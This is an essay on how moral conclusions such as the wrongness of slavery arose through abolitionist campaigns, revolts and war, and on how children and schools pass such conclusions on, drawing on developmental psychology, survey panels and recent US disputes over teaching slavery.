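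The tailor John Woolman was more persuasive. In a 1754 essay he asked white readers to suppose that their own ancestors had lived in constant servitude, without books or good company and treated with contempt. He then asked whether they would be any less abject than the enslaved people they looked down on. Four years later the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting, which governed Quakers in the region, excluded members who bought or sold slaves from its business affairs. *Philadelphia Yearly Meeting, 1758*, in the Quaker magazine Friends Journal, credits Woolman with this decision and calls the meeting the first organised Christian body to condemn slaveowning and take decisive steps against it. The magazine is not a neutral judge, but the rules did become steadily stricter. The American Battlefield Trust's *Quakers Address the Problem of Slavery* records that the meeting banned buying and selling slaves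 altogether in 1774, and in 1776 told local Quakers to expel members who refused to free theirs. By 1784, according to the Christian History Institute's *Seeking freedom*, every yearly meeting in North America prohibited slaveholding.

In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview with the magazine *Asterisk*, Brown explains why this happened among Quakers. They had no fixed creed, so dissenters could change the group from within. Giving up slaves also became a way of showing what it meant to be a Quaker. As a result, someone born into a Philadelphia Quaker family in 1790 inherited the rule against owning slaves as a condition of membership, whereas Woolman had needed to argue for it.

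### An essay and 519 petitions

In 1785 Peter Peckard, the Vice-Chancellor of Cambridge, set a Latin essay competition on whether it was lawful to enslave people against their will. Classics and Class' *Thomas Clarkson's Golden Latin Prose* traces Peckard's interest to the *Zong*, a slave ship whose crew had thrown more than a hundred captives overboard so that the owners could claim insurance. Thomas Clarkson, who had known little about the trade, learned about it mainly by reading the Philadelphia Quaker Anthony Benezet, and won the prize.

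Clarkson could not stop thinking about what he had read. As FEE, an American free-market foundation, retells the story, he kept getting off his horse on a journey soon afterwards, and finally sat down by the road at Wades Mill in Hertfordshire. He decided that if his essay was true, somebody ought to "see these calamities to their end". The writer Adam Hochschild says that if the antislavery movement became inevitable at any one moment, it was this one. Brown is more cautious, and thinks Britain might still have had a movement, though a different one, if Clarkson had died of smallpox at six. He also points out that Clarkson wanted to make a name for himself, but does not think this made him insincere.

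The Society for Effecting the Abolition of the Slave Trade began work in 1787, with Clarkson as its travelling organiser. Over 100,000 people signed petitions against the trade in 1788, according to UK Parliament's *The history of petitions*. Manchester's petition had 10,639 names, more than a fifth of the city's population, even though women could not sign (Understanding Slavery, *Campaigning against Slavery*). In 1792 Parliament received 519 petitions, of which the National Library of Scotland counts 185 from Scotland. Oldfield's *Popular politics and British anti-slavery* (1998) puts the signatures that year at 400,000.

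Ryrie gives a much higher figure of 1.5 million signatures between 1787 and 1791, which is hard to reconcile with the other counts. Even the lower total is one person in thirty, or perhaps one grown man in eight, in a population of about twelve million. Support had spread far beyond the Quakers, but the conclusion was still far from being taken for granted.

The House of Commons voted by 230 to 85 in 1792 to end the slave trade gradually, but the Lords did not agree. UK Parliament's *Petitioning Parliament* describes how planters, merchants and shipowners had petitioned in defence of the trade. The philosopher Agnes Tam, drawing on the historian Seymour Drescher, reports in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress* that the trade's defenders avoided questions of justice and talked about the economic cost of ending it. According to Ryrie, hardly anyone tried to build a Christian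 defence of the trade. So in Britain the moral defence of slave trading had largely dropped out of respectable debate by the 1790s, while the trade was at its height.

### Revolt, and two acts of Parliament

In August 1791 enslaved people revolted in Saint-Domingue, the French colony that is now Haiti and was then the richest in the Caribbean. By 1793 they were so strong that French officials there, who needed soldiers to fight Spain and Britain, declared them free. The National Convention in Paris abolished slavery in all French colonies in February 1794. In 1802 Napoleon sent an army to regain control of Saint-Domingue, and he restored slavery elsewhere in the French Caribbean. The former slaves defeated the army, and Haiti became independent in 1804.

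The Haitian Revolution was the greatest victory over slavery in the 1790s, but at first it made votes for abolition harder to win in the British Parliament. Newspapers carried stories of atrocities, the French Revolution had already frightened the propertied classes, and campaigners who spoke of human equality looked dangerously naive. Haiti is a clear exception to Brown's claim that no country abolished slavery independently of the example or power of the British Empire, because its people fought off a British army as well as a French one.

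Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807. That same year William Wilberforce, who had led the cause in the Commons, wrote that enslaved people were "as yet incapable" of enjoying freedom (Acton Institute, *Heroes and Monsters*). One of the most popular antislavery arguments could also support his view. Julia Jorati's *The Effects of Slavery on Enslaved People and Eighteenth-Century Antislavery Arguments* (2025) shows that many opponents of slavery answered claims of natural inferiority by saying that slavery itself stunted people's minds and characters. The formerly enslaved writer Olaudah Equiano, for example, asked whether slavery did not "depress the mind, and extinguish all its fire". Some antislavery writers concluded from this argument that enslaved people needed years of preparation before they could be free.

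Most abolitionists expected slavery to wither once the slave trade stopped, but it did not. A new society formed in 1823 promised only "Mitigation and Gradual Abolition" in its full name. Voters were among those who demanded more. Hansard's *Colonial Slavery* shows that on 10 November 1830 Henry Brougham presented 355 petitions against colonial slavery together, 283 of them from Yorkshire, and did not have them read, to save the House's time.

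Pressure to end slavery also came from the colonies. At the end of 1831 Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist deacon in Jamaica, led a mostly peaceful general strike of some 60,000 people. The planters answered with savage reprisals, and the authorities hanged Sharpe on 23 May 1832. He had told a missionary that white people had no more right to enslave black people than black people had to enslave white ones. Ryrie notes that the British public was angrier about what white mobs had done to white missionaries. The Act of 1833 freed about 800,000 people in the colonies and compensated their owners handsomely. The freed people got no money, and most of them first had to serve years of largely unpaid "apprenticeship", which ended early because it did not work.

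### The case for slavery in the American South

In the eighteenth century many white Southerners called slavery a regrettable inheritance, but from the 1830s their ministers and politicians increasingly defended it as good. They had several arguments for this, though people now tend to assume they had none.

The most powerful defence of slavery was biblical. Abraham owned slaves, St Paul sent a runaway back to his master, the laws of the Old Testament regulated slavery without forbidding it, and Christ never spoke against it. Southern theologians said that Christian slavery did not reduce a person to mere property, and that the master held his slaves as a sacred trust and owed them care in return for their labour. When abolitionists pointed to whippings, or to laws that forbade slaves to read and did not recognise their marriages, the theologians agreed that the system needed reform. They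 blamed the delay on abolitionist agitation, which they said made masters afraid to relax their control.

The Virginian writer George Fitzhugh defended slavery on economic grounds, arguing that slaves lived better than Northern factory workers, whose employers dismissed them when trade was bad. Proslavery writers also made a racial argument, which Jorati sets out in two premises. The first is that it is permissible to enslave anyone who by nature lacks a certain capacity, such as foresight, and the second is that Black people by nature lack it. Antislavery writers usually attacked the second premise and granted the first for the sake of argument. They conceded more than they needed to, since a person's lack of foresight would not give anyone the right to sell her children.

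The claim that slaves were better off than Northern factory workers could be tested, and it failed. As the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson points out in the Prindle Institute's *Learning from History with Elizabeth Anderson*, slaves kept escaping to the North, while no stream of Northern workers went south to become slaves.

The biblical argument was harder to answer, and Ryrie judges that in debating terms the proslavery side had the upper hand. One abolitionist minister preached in 1860 that people should judge the Bible by freedom instead of judging slavery by the Bible. More moderate Protestants, such as William Ellery Channing, could not go that far. According to *The Problem of Moral Progress*, they argued that slavery had been acceptable in biblical times but had since become a sin, which required a theory of moral progress. That idea was deeply unorthodox, but it later became fundamental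 to liberal Protestantism.

War, rather than the debate, ended American slavery, which was not dying out by itself. In 1860 two-thirds of the richest Americans lived in the South, and the market value of slaves equalled about 80 per cent of a year's national output, according to an essay in The New York Review of Books. In 1858 Abraham Lincoln guessed that peaceful extinction would take at least a hundred years. Instead, eleven states seceded after his election, and the war that followed killed some 750,000 soldiers. The North's victory and the constitutional amendment of December 1865 freed about four million people.

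### How the defences stopped

Ryrie says that no serious Protestant defended slavery again after the war. This seems right if it means that none defended restoring slavery, and the change was remarkably fast, since learned ministers had been defending it five years earlier. But many white Americans went on defending the slavery of the past. The New York Review essay describes how, as North and South reconciled, writers and historians portrayed the abolitionists as fanatics, a view that lasted until the civil rights movement of the 1960s. Ulrich B. Phillips, a leading historian of slavery, still described plantations as a kind of school in his *American Negro Slavery* of 1918.

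Brazil was the last country in the Americas to abolish slavery. In 1887 and 1888 enslaved people walked off the coffee plantations of São Paulo in large numbers, and army officers asked the government not to send soldiers after them. On 13 May 1888 Parliament passed a very short law ending slavery, which gave owners no compensation.

When members of the League of Nations signed the Slavery Convention in September 1926, governments were arguing only about how fast and how widely to abolish slavery. The Convention defined slavery as the condition of a person over whom someone exercises any of the powers of ownership. States that joined promised to abolish it "progressively and as soon as possible", and colonial powers kept the right to use forced labour for public purposes. Article 4 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in December 1948, forbids slavery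 and the slave trade in all their forms, without such qualifications and without giving a reason. No state voted against the Declaration. Saudi Arabia, where slavery remained legal until 1962, abstained, but its recorded objections concerned marriage and religion.

The defences of slavery disappeared at different times and in different ways. In Britain the moral defence faded first, and the economic one lasted until 1833. In the United States a confident moral defence lasted until the South lost the Civil War. By 1948 a government could still practise slavery, but it could not expect a public defence of slavery to be taken seriously.

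### Abolition did not pay

Drescher showed that Britain's slave trade was thriving when Britain abolished it, and he called abolition an act of "econocide". Brown agrees that the movement arose at the trade's height. This evidence, along with the American figures for 1860, counts against a view historians took seriously for a long time, that people condemned slavery once it stopped being profitable. If that view were right, the moral story would be almost irrelevant.

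Drescher's finding that abolition went against Britain's economic interest does not show that it was a sacrifice for those who demanded it. The profits of the slave trade went to relatively few people, as Ryrie notes, and most Britons stood to lose little beyond cheap sugar and tobacco. This would help explain why the same public that signed petitions in 1792 was slower to act on other matters that affected its own finances.

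Nigel Pleasants offers a subtler economic explanation, that people had to see wage labour as a workable alternative to slavery. In his 2010 paper, he argues that the barrier to abolition had been practical, not ignorance that slavery was wrong. In the colony of Georgia, for example, the founders banned slavery in the 1730s, but colonists complained that a white man who could not buy a slave had to work like one, and the ban ended in 1751.

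But the Dutch had one of the most commercial economies in Europe, with plenty of wage labourers, and they kept colonial slavery until 1863 with hardly any abolitionist movement. England, too, had wage labour for centuries before 1787. A visible alternative to slavery may have been necessary for abolition, but it does not explain why the campaign began when and where it did.

### Did people reason their way there?

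The philosophers Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell give reasoning a much larger part. In *A Better Ape* (2022) they describe consistency reasoning, in which a person notices that she judges two cases differently although, by her own standards, they are alike in every morally relevant way. She can live with the inconsistency or give up the judgement that is harder to defend. Kumar and Campbell argue that when people also learn new facts about how others live and suffer, this reasoning tends to make them more inclusive. For example, an Englishman who was outraged when North African corsairs enslaved English sailors might read what Liverpool's slave-ship captains were doing and find that he could not condemn one and excuse the other. Woolman's appeal to his readers' ancestors works in much the same way.

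Paul Rehren and Charlie Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, examine the evidence for this theory and conclude that nobody yet knows whether moral reasoning directly causes moral progress. Reasoning is a *direct* cause if people change their own minds by reasoning, in large enough numbers to add up to a change across society. It is an *indirect* cause if a few people reason their way to a new view and the rest adopt it through conformity, law, rhetoric or the influence of admired people. Rehren and Blunden question only the direct route, which is the one Kumar and Campbell defend.

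Some evidence that people revise their moral judgements to make them consistent comes from psychology. In one experiment, people judged variants of the trolley dilemma, in which saving five lives means either pushing one person to his death or diverting a danger towards him. They rated the two actions more alike if they read the pushing case first. Kumar and Campbell suggest that people saw no relevant difference between the cases and adjusted their judgements to match.

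Rehren and Blunden reply that the experimenters did not test this explanation and that other explanations also fit the results. The effect was also small, about half a point on a seven-point scale, whereas someone who stops believing slavery is just has reversed her opinion. Small shifts could add up if people reasoned about an issue often and each shift lasted, but Rehren and Blunden know of no study that has measured either. A wider review of experiments that encouraged or discouraged reflection found that most had no significant effect on moral judgements.

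Kumar and Campbell also offer historical evidence, arguing that people came to condemn slavery as they learned more about it. Rehren and Blunden say that inferring a cause from history requires showing that the two changes went together, that the supposed cause came first, and that nothing else produced both. On the first point, Kumar and Campbell mainly show that people had better access to the facts, but people often ignore facts they could easily look up. Over three decades, the internet has given the public far more scientific information, yet average scientific knowledge has barely changed.

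The changes must also have happened in the same individuals, which national trends cannot show. Suppose that in a town of a hundred people, forty read about the slave ships and forty came to condemn the trade. Even if reading made no difference, we would expect about sixteen people to have done both, and both totals would still have risen. Historians would need to know whether the number who did both was much larger than sixteen, and no record can show this.

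The order of events is just as uncertain, because people who already disliked slavery may have sought out the pamphlets, and some speakers may have joined a cause that was already winning. Rehren and Blunden illustrate the problem of hidden causes with an imagined survey in which people who carry a phone in their breast pocket get more lung cancer. The phone is harmless, but smokers put it there because their other pockets are full of cigarettes. In the same way, a Manchester family in 1788 might have both received abolitionist pamphlets and condemned the slave trade because of its chapel, in which case the pamphlets changed nothing.

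Even if new facts did change people's minds, they may have done so through sympathy, guilt and outrage rather than reasoning. Studies of contact between social groups suggest that contact reduces prejudice mainly through feelings. The history of abolition favours the critics on this point. One of the campaign's most famous publications was a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* with 454 people packed into its hold. Clarkson wrote that it seemed to make "an instantaneous impression of horror" on everyone who saw it, which does not sound much like the comparison of cases.

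Convincing evidence would require measuring the same people repeatedly, recording their moral beliefs, how much they reasoned, and what else influenced them. Nobody did this in 1788, so Rehren and Blunden think the historical argument is not viable for now. They think psychologists could still improve the general case by studying how often people reason about morality in ordinary life and whether the effects last.

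They acknowledge that their critique does not show reasoning was unimportant. It sets a standard that no rival explanation of abolition has met either. It also leaves the indirect route open, and the history of slavery fits that route better. Clarkson set out to win a prize, argued his way to a conclusion and acted on it, though this too rests on his own later account. There is no record of most of the 400,000 people who signed petitions against the slave trade in 1792 doing the same. They went to meetings, heard sermons, saw their neighbours signing and were visited by a travelling organiser.

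### Struggle and honour

Anderson thinks that arguing with slaveholders was bound to fail, because power over other people distorts moral judgement. People who can enforce their wishes come to mistake what they want for what is right. This is a serious problem for consistency reasoning, which works only if a person already sees two cases as alike. A planter who believed that Africans were different by nature could accept the Golden Rule and still deny that it ruled out slavery.

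Anderson's best example is the French philosopher Condorcet, who opposed slavery and believed in universal rights. Yet in 1781 he proposed a form of emancipation that would have left many people enslaved for decades, imagining that a sudden release would bring revenge and economic collapse. He later demanded immediate equal rights for women. Anderson infers that he was biased, since he would not accept delay for people like those he knew.

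Her remedy is contention, in which oppressed people make their case in ways the powerful cannot ignore. By escaping, breaking tools and striking, enslaved people showed slaveholders that they did not accept slavery. This account fits Saint-Domingue very well, and Jamaica and Brazil fairly well. Tam objects that it does not fit the British campaign of 1787 to 1807, in which white Britons mostly addressed other white Britons. Equiano and a few other Black abolitionists took part, but their part was not equal. Brown adds that abolitionists rarely asked enslaved people what they wanted.

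Tam explains the British campaign against slavery by national honour. On her account, Britons already knew that slavery was wrong, but a social norm bound them to support the trade because they took pride in prosperity, property and commerce. The abolitionists presented slavery as un-British. They called the planters "colonials", addressed their pamphlets to "Britons", and argued that British freedom meant freedom from arbitrary power. The public's reading of Lord Mansfield's ruling in Somerset's case (1772) as a declaration that English law did not recognise slavery also helped. Kwame Anthony Appiah, who also explains the end of footbinding by honour, thinks British workers had a further motive, since slavery associated their own kind of labour with disgrace.

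Honour explains the timing better than rival explanations do. Britain had just lost its American colonies, and during the quarrel each side had blamed the other for slavery. Many Protestants saw the defeat as God's punishment for a national sin, which differs from dishonour but would have had a similar effect. Tam's account is weakest where it claims that people already knew slavery was wrong. To show how strong the norm was, she herself cites the Scottish writer Robert Bisset, who remarked that when the trade was growing, even enemies of arbitrary power never questioned "the justice of Negro slavery". If he was right, the moral belief itself had to change.

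People can also appeal to honour on either side. Southern planters thought that giving way to the North would disgrace them. An appeal to honour works against a practice only after somebody has persuaded people that the practice is shameful, so honour cannot be the whole explanation.

### Laws that changed the next argument

Julia Hermann's explanation is the least tidy and probably the closest to the record. *The dynamics of moral progress* argues that changes in belief and changes in institutions are so intertwined that neither simply causes the other. In Britain, each prompted the other for almost fifty years. After Parliament banned the trade, campaigners feared that planters were smuggling people in, so they asked for a register of slaves. They then asked for milder treatment, and the planters' refusal to cooperate convinced many campaigners that only emancipation would work. Brown traces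 each of these steps. In 1787 even most abolitionists were not asking for emancipation, but by 1833 it was a majority position, partly because people had watched earlier reforms fail.

Hermann's account is hard to test because it allows influence in every direction, but it matches the conditions for a cumulative gain, since campaigners kept the ban of 1807 and built on it. It also explains how the conclusion spread. After 1815 Britain used diplomacy and its navy to press other countries into ending their slave trades, and Brown doubts that Portugal, France or the Netherlands would have done so otherwise. Once their governments had changed the law, later generations grew up with the trade already a crime.

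Later generations therefore inherited the outcome of essays and sermons, but also of escapes, strikes, parliamentary votes, naval patrols and a civil war. A pupil who worked through every argument for and against slavery would repeat only part of what produced her belief that slavery is wrong. She might even find, as moderate Protestants did in the 1840s, that the arguments were evenly matched on some of the premises people then shared.

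She would also be missing what people learned by trying free labour. Whether a sugar colony or a cotton state could survive without slaves was an open question for Condorcet and Wilberforce. The abstract of Anderson's *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014) describes how Haiti, Jamaica and the United States all experimented with free labour after emancipation, and how freed people fought over its terms. Many of them preferred to grow their own food and spend time with their families instead of working plantation hours. White observers took this for laziness, though free people with a choice might be expected to do the same. Nobody now needs to repeat these experiments, or even to know that they took place.

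Because so much depended on force, the outcome might have been different. Brown thinks slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century, and if the Confederacy had won, children in Alabama might have inherited the opposite conclusion with equal confidence. Anderson's answer, in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), is to judge a moral change by the process that produced it. A change gives reason to think that things have improved if it came about through learning, for example by removing a bias or trying a new way of living. A war is not a learning process, but this one took away the masters' power to speak for the people they owned, and the freed people then spoke for themselves. They quarrelled with their former owners about wages, land and hours, but they did not campaign anywhere to return to slavery. A Confederate victory would have kept that evidence from emerging.

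## How do children acquire moral conclusions, and what do schools add?

Even in a society where no adult argues about slavery, each child has to learn that it is wrong. By the time they first hear about it, most children already know that it is wrong to hurt people, to take their things or to split up a family, so someone only has to tell them that slaveholders did all of this. Children pick up these earlier conclusions from what adults tell them, stories, how people react to their behaviour, words that carry a judgement, and trying things out.

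Direct instruction is the easiest of these to notice, but it may not be the most important. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* cites earlier fieldwork among the Aka, who forage in the Congo Basin. That fieldwork reported that adults instruct children in practical skills but pass on social norms by teasing and showing disapproval. Aka children also say that adults first told them to watch how food was served, then asked them to carry the plates round.

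In their second and third years, children hit, bite and kick more than at any other age, often without provocation, and their mothers respond with angry prohibitions. Killen and Dahl (2021) point out in *Moral Reasoning Enables Developmental and Societal Change* that children show clear signs of guilt about such acts only after months of these encounters.

Some stories affect children's honesty more than others. In a 2014 experiment, the psychologist Kang Lee and colleagues told children aged three to seven not to peek at a toy, left them alone with it, and later read them a story before asking whether they had peeked. Children who heard *Pinocchio* or *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, in which liars suffer, were no more honest than those who heard a story unrelated to lying. Children confessed more often after hearing an early biographer's invented story about George Washington, in which the young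 Washington admits to cutting down a cherry tree and his father praises him.

Children learn a description and a judgement together when they learn words for what philosophers call thick concepts. People seldom call an act "cruel" if they approve of it, so a child who learns which acts are cruel also learns to condemn them. The word "racist" came into wide use only in the 1930s, and a ten-year-old can use it to make in a sentence an objection that John Woolman needed an essay to make. Children can also learn mistaken judgements this way. White children in segregated Alabama learned from the word "uppity" the view that a Black person who expected equal treatment was misbehaving.

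### Rules that nobody taught

Children also see rules where adults intended none. *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (Schmidt, Butler and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments, each with 48 three-year-olds from a German city. In the second, an adult took junk out of a rubbish bag, laughed at it and did something pointless with it, such as pushing a damaged snail shell along with a piece of wood. She did this once and never suggested that it was the right way. A hand puppet that had been "asleep" then came back and pushed the shell differently. The first experiment was similar, except that the objects came from the adult's own bag and some were manufactured tools.

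Each child saw four such scenes. The table gives the average number in which the child objected to what the puppet did:

| How the adult acted | Objects from her own bag | Objects from a rubbish bag |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately, showing the child | 1.56 | 0.94 |
| Deliberately, as a stranger at another table | 1.13 | 0.81 |
| By accident, saying "Oops!" | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Children objected about as often after watching a stranger as after a demonstration meant for them, but much less often after an accident. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that when three-year-olds see one person do something on purpose, they readily infer that everyone ought to do it.

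The evidence for this is only suggestive. Each group had just 16 children, and even the children in the top row let the puppet's behaviour pass in most scenes, perhaps because some were shy. Schmidt and colleagues also counted remarks such as "Push it with this one!", which could be friendly advice. Pushing a snail shell the wrong way also harms nobody, so the findings may not extend to moral rules. Still, if children are this quick to find rules, a society can pass on conclusions that no one sets out to teach. For example, a child in a slaveholding house who saw some people sit at the table and others stand behind it would have needed no lesson to infer a rule.

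### Children in eight societies

In *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development*, House, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2019) studied how children come to share the norms of the adults around them. They tested 833 children aged 4 to 17 and 255 adults in eight societies, including city-dwellers in Berlin, Phoenix and Pune and Hadza foragers in Tanzania. Each person could keep two rewards, or keep one and give the other to an anonymous person of about the same age. Just over half of adults shared in Phoenix, compared with about a fifth among the Hadza and the Shuar of Ecuador.

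Young children's choices did not follow this pattern. The youngest children were least likely to share in Berlin and the Argentine city of La Plata, where adults were most likely to. Children's choices began to resemble those of adults in their own society at about age eight, and the resemblance was statistically reliable from about ten. In Pune and on the island of Tanna in Vanuatu, however, older children shared less than adults did. House and colleagues suggest that these children had no clear norm to follow because the adults were evenly divided.

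This resemblance does not prove that children learned from adults, since people in the same society also have similar incomes and neighbours. But House and colleagues also ran an experiment in six of the societies, in which children watched a video of a local adult before choosing. Compared with children who heard the adult say that both choices were fine, those who heard that sharing was right had roughly four times the odds of sharing, and those who heard that keeping both rewards was right had about a third of the odds.

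Children responded to the videos similarly in all six societies, though those in Berlin and Phoenix did so from an earlier age. The experiment shows that an adult can teach selfishness as well as generosity, but it measured only what children did straight afterwards, so it can't show whether the lesson lasted. Children also start to enforce norms on others at about the same age. *Social norms and cultural diversity in the development of third-party punishment* (2020), a study of 603 children in six societies, reports that they began to punish people for being selfish to others in middle childhood.

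### Children who disagree with adults

The psychologist Elliot Turiel argues that children construct morality by reasoning about what happens when people hurt, help and cheat one another, rather than mainly absorbing it from adults. His best evidence is that children treat moral rules differently from conventions. Three- and four-year-olds typically say that hitting would be wrong even in a place with no rule against it, and even if an adult allowed it. But they accept that rules about clothes or table manners could be different elsewhere. If children simply copied adults, it would be odd for them to think that adults can change some rules but not others.

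Killen and Dahl extend this account with several studies in which children go against those around them. They define moral reasoning as moving from one thought to another in line with moral principles that a person endorses. In one study, preschoolers watched a majority refuse to share food with a hungry child and shared their own anyway, though they went along with the majority when the child's need seemed small. In another, children saw two schools whose pupils were of different races, one of which had fewer supplies. Five- and six-year-olds favoured the school whose pupils shared their race, but ten- and eleven-year-olds gave more to a disadvantaged minority school whatever their own race.

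These studies are good evidence that children don't simply believe whatever adults tell them, but weaker evidence about where children's reasons come from. A three-year-old who says that hitting is wrong because it hurts has probably heard adults say so many times. Killen and Dahl allow that reasoning can become so rehearsed that it is quick and unspoken. This is plausible, but it makes reasoning hard to distinguish from repeating a familiar rule. One useful test is to ask children about a case where hitting doesn't hurt. Those who think hitting is wrong because it hurts tend to judge that case differently, which a child who had only memorised the rule would have no reason to do.

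Killen and Dahl also argue that children's ability to reason about fairness enables societies to change. One of their examples is Mary Beth Tinker, who was 13 when her school suspended her for wearing a black armband to protest against the Vietnam War. In 1969 the Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to two that pupils had a right to free expression. Tinker reasoned for herself, but as Killen and Dahl point out, she had the support of a Quaker community, and she appealed to a constitutional right that was already 178 years old.

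### What inheritance explains

A child can learn from her own experience that being hit hurts, and she may need little help to conclude that hitting is wrong. Dahl and Srinivasan (2026), in *Moral Development*, report that most children everywhere think unprovoked violence is wrong. Children in different cultures disagree more about whether it is right to use force to defend one's honour or to obey someone in authority.

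Inheritance is most useful for explaining these differences. The planter's son in Jamaica knew that whipping hurt, but the adults around him had taught him whose pain mattered and who had the right to inflict it. Children who reason equally well from different starting points can reach opposite conclusions about slavery. The constructivist account allows for this, since Killen and Dahl accept that ideas about who counts as a full person have changed through history.

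Inheritance does not explain why the young sometimes reject what their elders taught them. Dahl and Srinivasan say theories of how parents pass on values have not usually addressed this, and they describe three ways in which people's moral views change as they grow up: they acquire new concerns, get better at weighing one concern against another, and learn new facts.

Parents may also hand down principles together with exceptions, and their children may keep the principle and drop the exception. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) reports that more than 40 per cent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage in 1972. Many of them presumably also taught their children to treat people fairly. The exception depended on beliefs about race that grew harder to defend, while the principle remained in daily use. Children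 would then reject some of their parents' views partly because of a principle their parents taught them, but rejecting parents' views doesn't always lead to progress. In the 1830s, many white Southerners rejected their elders' regret about slavery and continued to hold slaves.

### Views that people keep for life

Support for banning interracial marriage fell so far that the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American opinion, dropped the question after about thirty years. People could have changed their minds, or supporters of a ban could have died and been replaced by younger people with different views. Kiley and Vaisey devised a test to tell these processes apart.

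They compare two models of how a person answers the same survey question year after year. In the *settled dispositions* model, each answer is a fixed personal tendency plus a temporary fluctuation:

answer now = fixed tendency + fluctuation

In the *active updating* model, each answer starts from the last one, so any change carries forward:

answer now = last answer + change

Suppose a man says in 2006 that a working mother can have as warm a relationship with her children as any other mother, and denies it in 2008. If he has changed his mind, his 2010 answer should be closer to his 2008 answer than to his 2006 one. If his view is settled and his answers just fluctuate around it, his 2010 answer should be no closer to one than to the other.

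Kiley and Vaisey applied this test to 183 questions that the General Social Survey asked the same people repeatedly between 2006 and 2014. The results were more consistent with settled dispositions than with lasting change. Most changes in people's answers were temporary or due to measurement error. Lasting changes were somewhat more common among younger adults, on high-profile issues, and in public behaviour such as going to church.

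These panels followed people for only a few years, so they could miss slow change. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, used six long-running panels and found lasting changes over people's lives, but these were small compared with the stable differences between people.

Moral opinion changes when adults change their minds, as well as when new generations replace old ones. According to the polling company Gallup, support for same-sex marriage in the United States rose from 27 per cent in 1996 to 70 per cent in 2021. In 25 years, newcomers replace roughly two-fifths of a country's adults. Even if only 15 per cent of those who died had supported same-sex marriage, and 85 per cent of the newcomers did, replacement would account for about 28 points of the 43-point rise, so millions of living adults must also have changed their minds.

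On most questions, though, the views people bring into adulthood seem to matter most. They may not have learned these views from their parents or teachers, since someone who reasoned her way to a view at seventeen might also keep it for life. But if adult views are fairly stable, a change in what children learn can take decades to show up in national opinion. A country could stop teaching something important for twenty years and see little difference in the polls.

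### What a textbook can change

Schools' contribution is hard to isolate because curricula often change when the rest of society is changing too. A Chinese reform largely avoided this problem. Between 2004 and 2010 the government introduced new politics textbooks for senior high schools, with the stated aim of shaping pupils' beliefs. Provinces adopted them in different years, and pupils in the same province who started one year apart, on either side of the change, studied from different books. In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University undergraduates from both groups.

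Students who had used the new books trusted government officials more, thought China more democratic, and were more sceptical of unrestricted markets, as the government had intended. Their trust in banks, foreign investors and people in general did not change, which suggests that the textbooks changed specific attitudes. The effects were typically 10 to 20 per cent of a standard deviation, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to between the 54th and 58th.

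The reform had no statistically significant effect on national identity, and students' views on protecting the environment moved slightly in the opposite direction from what was intended, perhaps because they saw environmental protection as a threat to economic growth. The students attended an elite university and may differ from other Chinese teenagers. The figures come from comparing two sets of books, so they don't measure the effect of schooling as a whole. They do show that a government can use schools to shift political opinions a little, whether or not the new opinions are better.

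Schools probably contribute less to children's belief that slavery is wrong than to their knowledge of its history. A pupil in Ohio or Leeds already hears that it is wrong from everyone around her, and would very likely believe it even if her school never mentioned it. Her school can teach her what she is much less likely to learn at home, such as how slavery worked, who defended it and why, and what it took to end it.

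### The conclusion without the history

American schools seem to do this badly. For its report *Teaching Hard History* (2018), the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organisation, surveyed 1,000 pupils in their last year of high school. Only 8 per cent identified slavery as the reason the South left the Union, and nearly half chose taxes on imported goods. Pupils who guessed at random would have done better, so many must have learned something false. About two-thirds did not know that ending slavery had required a constitutional amendment. Of the more than 1,700 social studies teachers the Center also surveyed, 58 per cent were dissatisfied with their textbooks' coverage of slavery.

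The Center campaigns for more teaching on the subject, so it has a reason to stress bad results, but other evidence also shows that pupils know little history. In the 2022 national assessment of American history, which covers far more than slavery, only 13 per cent of thirteen- and fourteen-year-olds reached the "proficient" level. *American Lesson Plan* (2024), the American Historical Association's report on a survey of more than 3,000 history teachers in nine states, found little sign that they were pushing a political line. Many relied on free materials from federal museums and archives.

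The survey of pupils did not measure whether they thought slavery was wrong, but hardly any American teenager would deny that it was. Together with the survey's results, this suggests that many pupils have received the conclusion without the history. That is a problem even if they are unlikely to abandon the conclusion. In *The Surprising Science of Moral Growth*, Dahl argues that when people regard a moral truth as obvious, they tend to assume that anyone who failed to see it was selfish or irrational. He mentions Thomas Jefferson, who said he opposed slavery but enslaved hundreds of people. A pupil who thinks that only monsters could have kept slaves has learned little about how otherwise thoughtful people come to accept something terrible, and may not expect that she could do the same.

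### Disputes over slavery in schools and museums

In 2025 the American federal government intervened in how schools and museums present this history. In January President Donald Trump signed an order called *Ending Radical Indoctrination in K-12 Schooling*. It told officials to plan how to withhold federal money from schools that taught, among other things, that the United States is fundamentally racist. It also promoted "patriotic education", which includes showing how the country has "admirably grown closer to its noble principles". A second order, in March, covered the Smithsonian museums and federal parks and monuments, whose displays were not to "inappropriately disparage Americans past or living".

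That August the White House began a review of eight Smithsonian museums, and Trump complained on social media that they dwelt on "how bad Slavery was". Lindsey Halligan, an aide working on the review, said the country's involvement in slavery was awful and that "no one thinks otherwise", but she thought the museums overemphasised it and should say more about the country's progress since. The American Historical Association replied that the March order misrepresented the Smithsonian's work, and that an honest history includes the achievements and the painful parts.

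In January 2026 the National Park Service took down panels about slavery at the President's House in Philadelphia, where Washington lived as president and kept nine enslaved people. One of them, Ona Judge, escaped in 1796 and never returned. The city sued, and the government argued that it could choose what message it conveys at its own sites. In February a federal judge, Cynthia Rufe, ordered the Park Service to restore the panels and compared its position to the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The government appealed.

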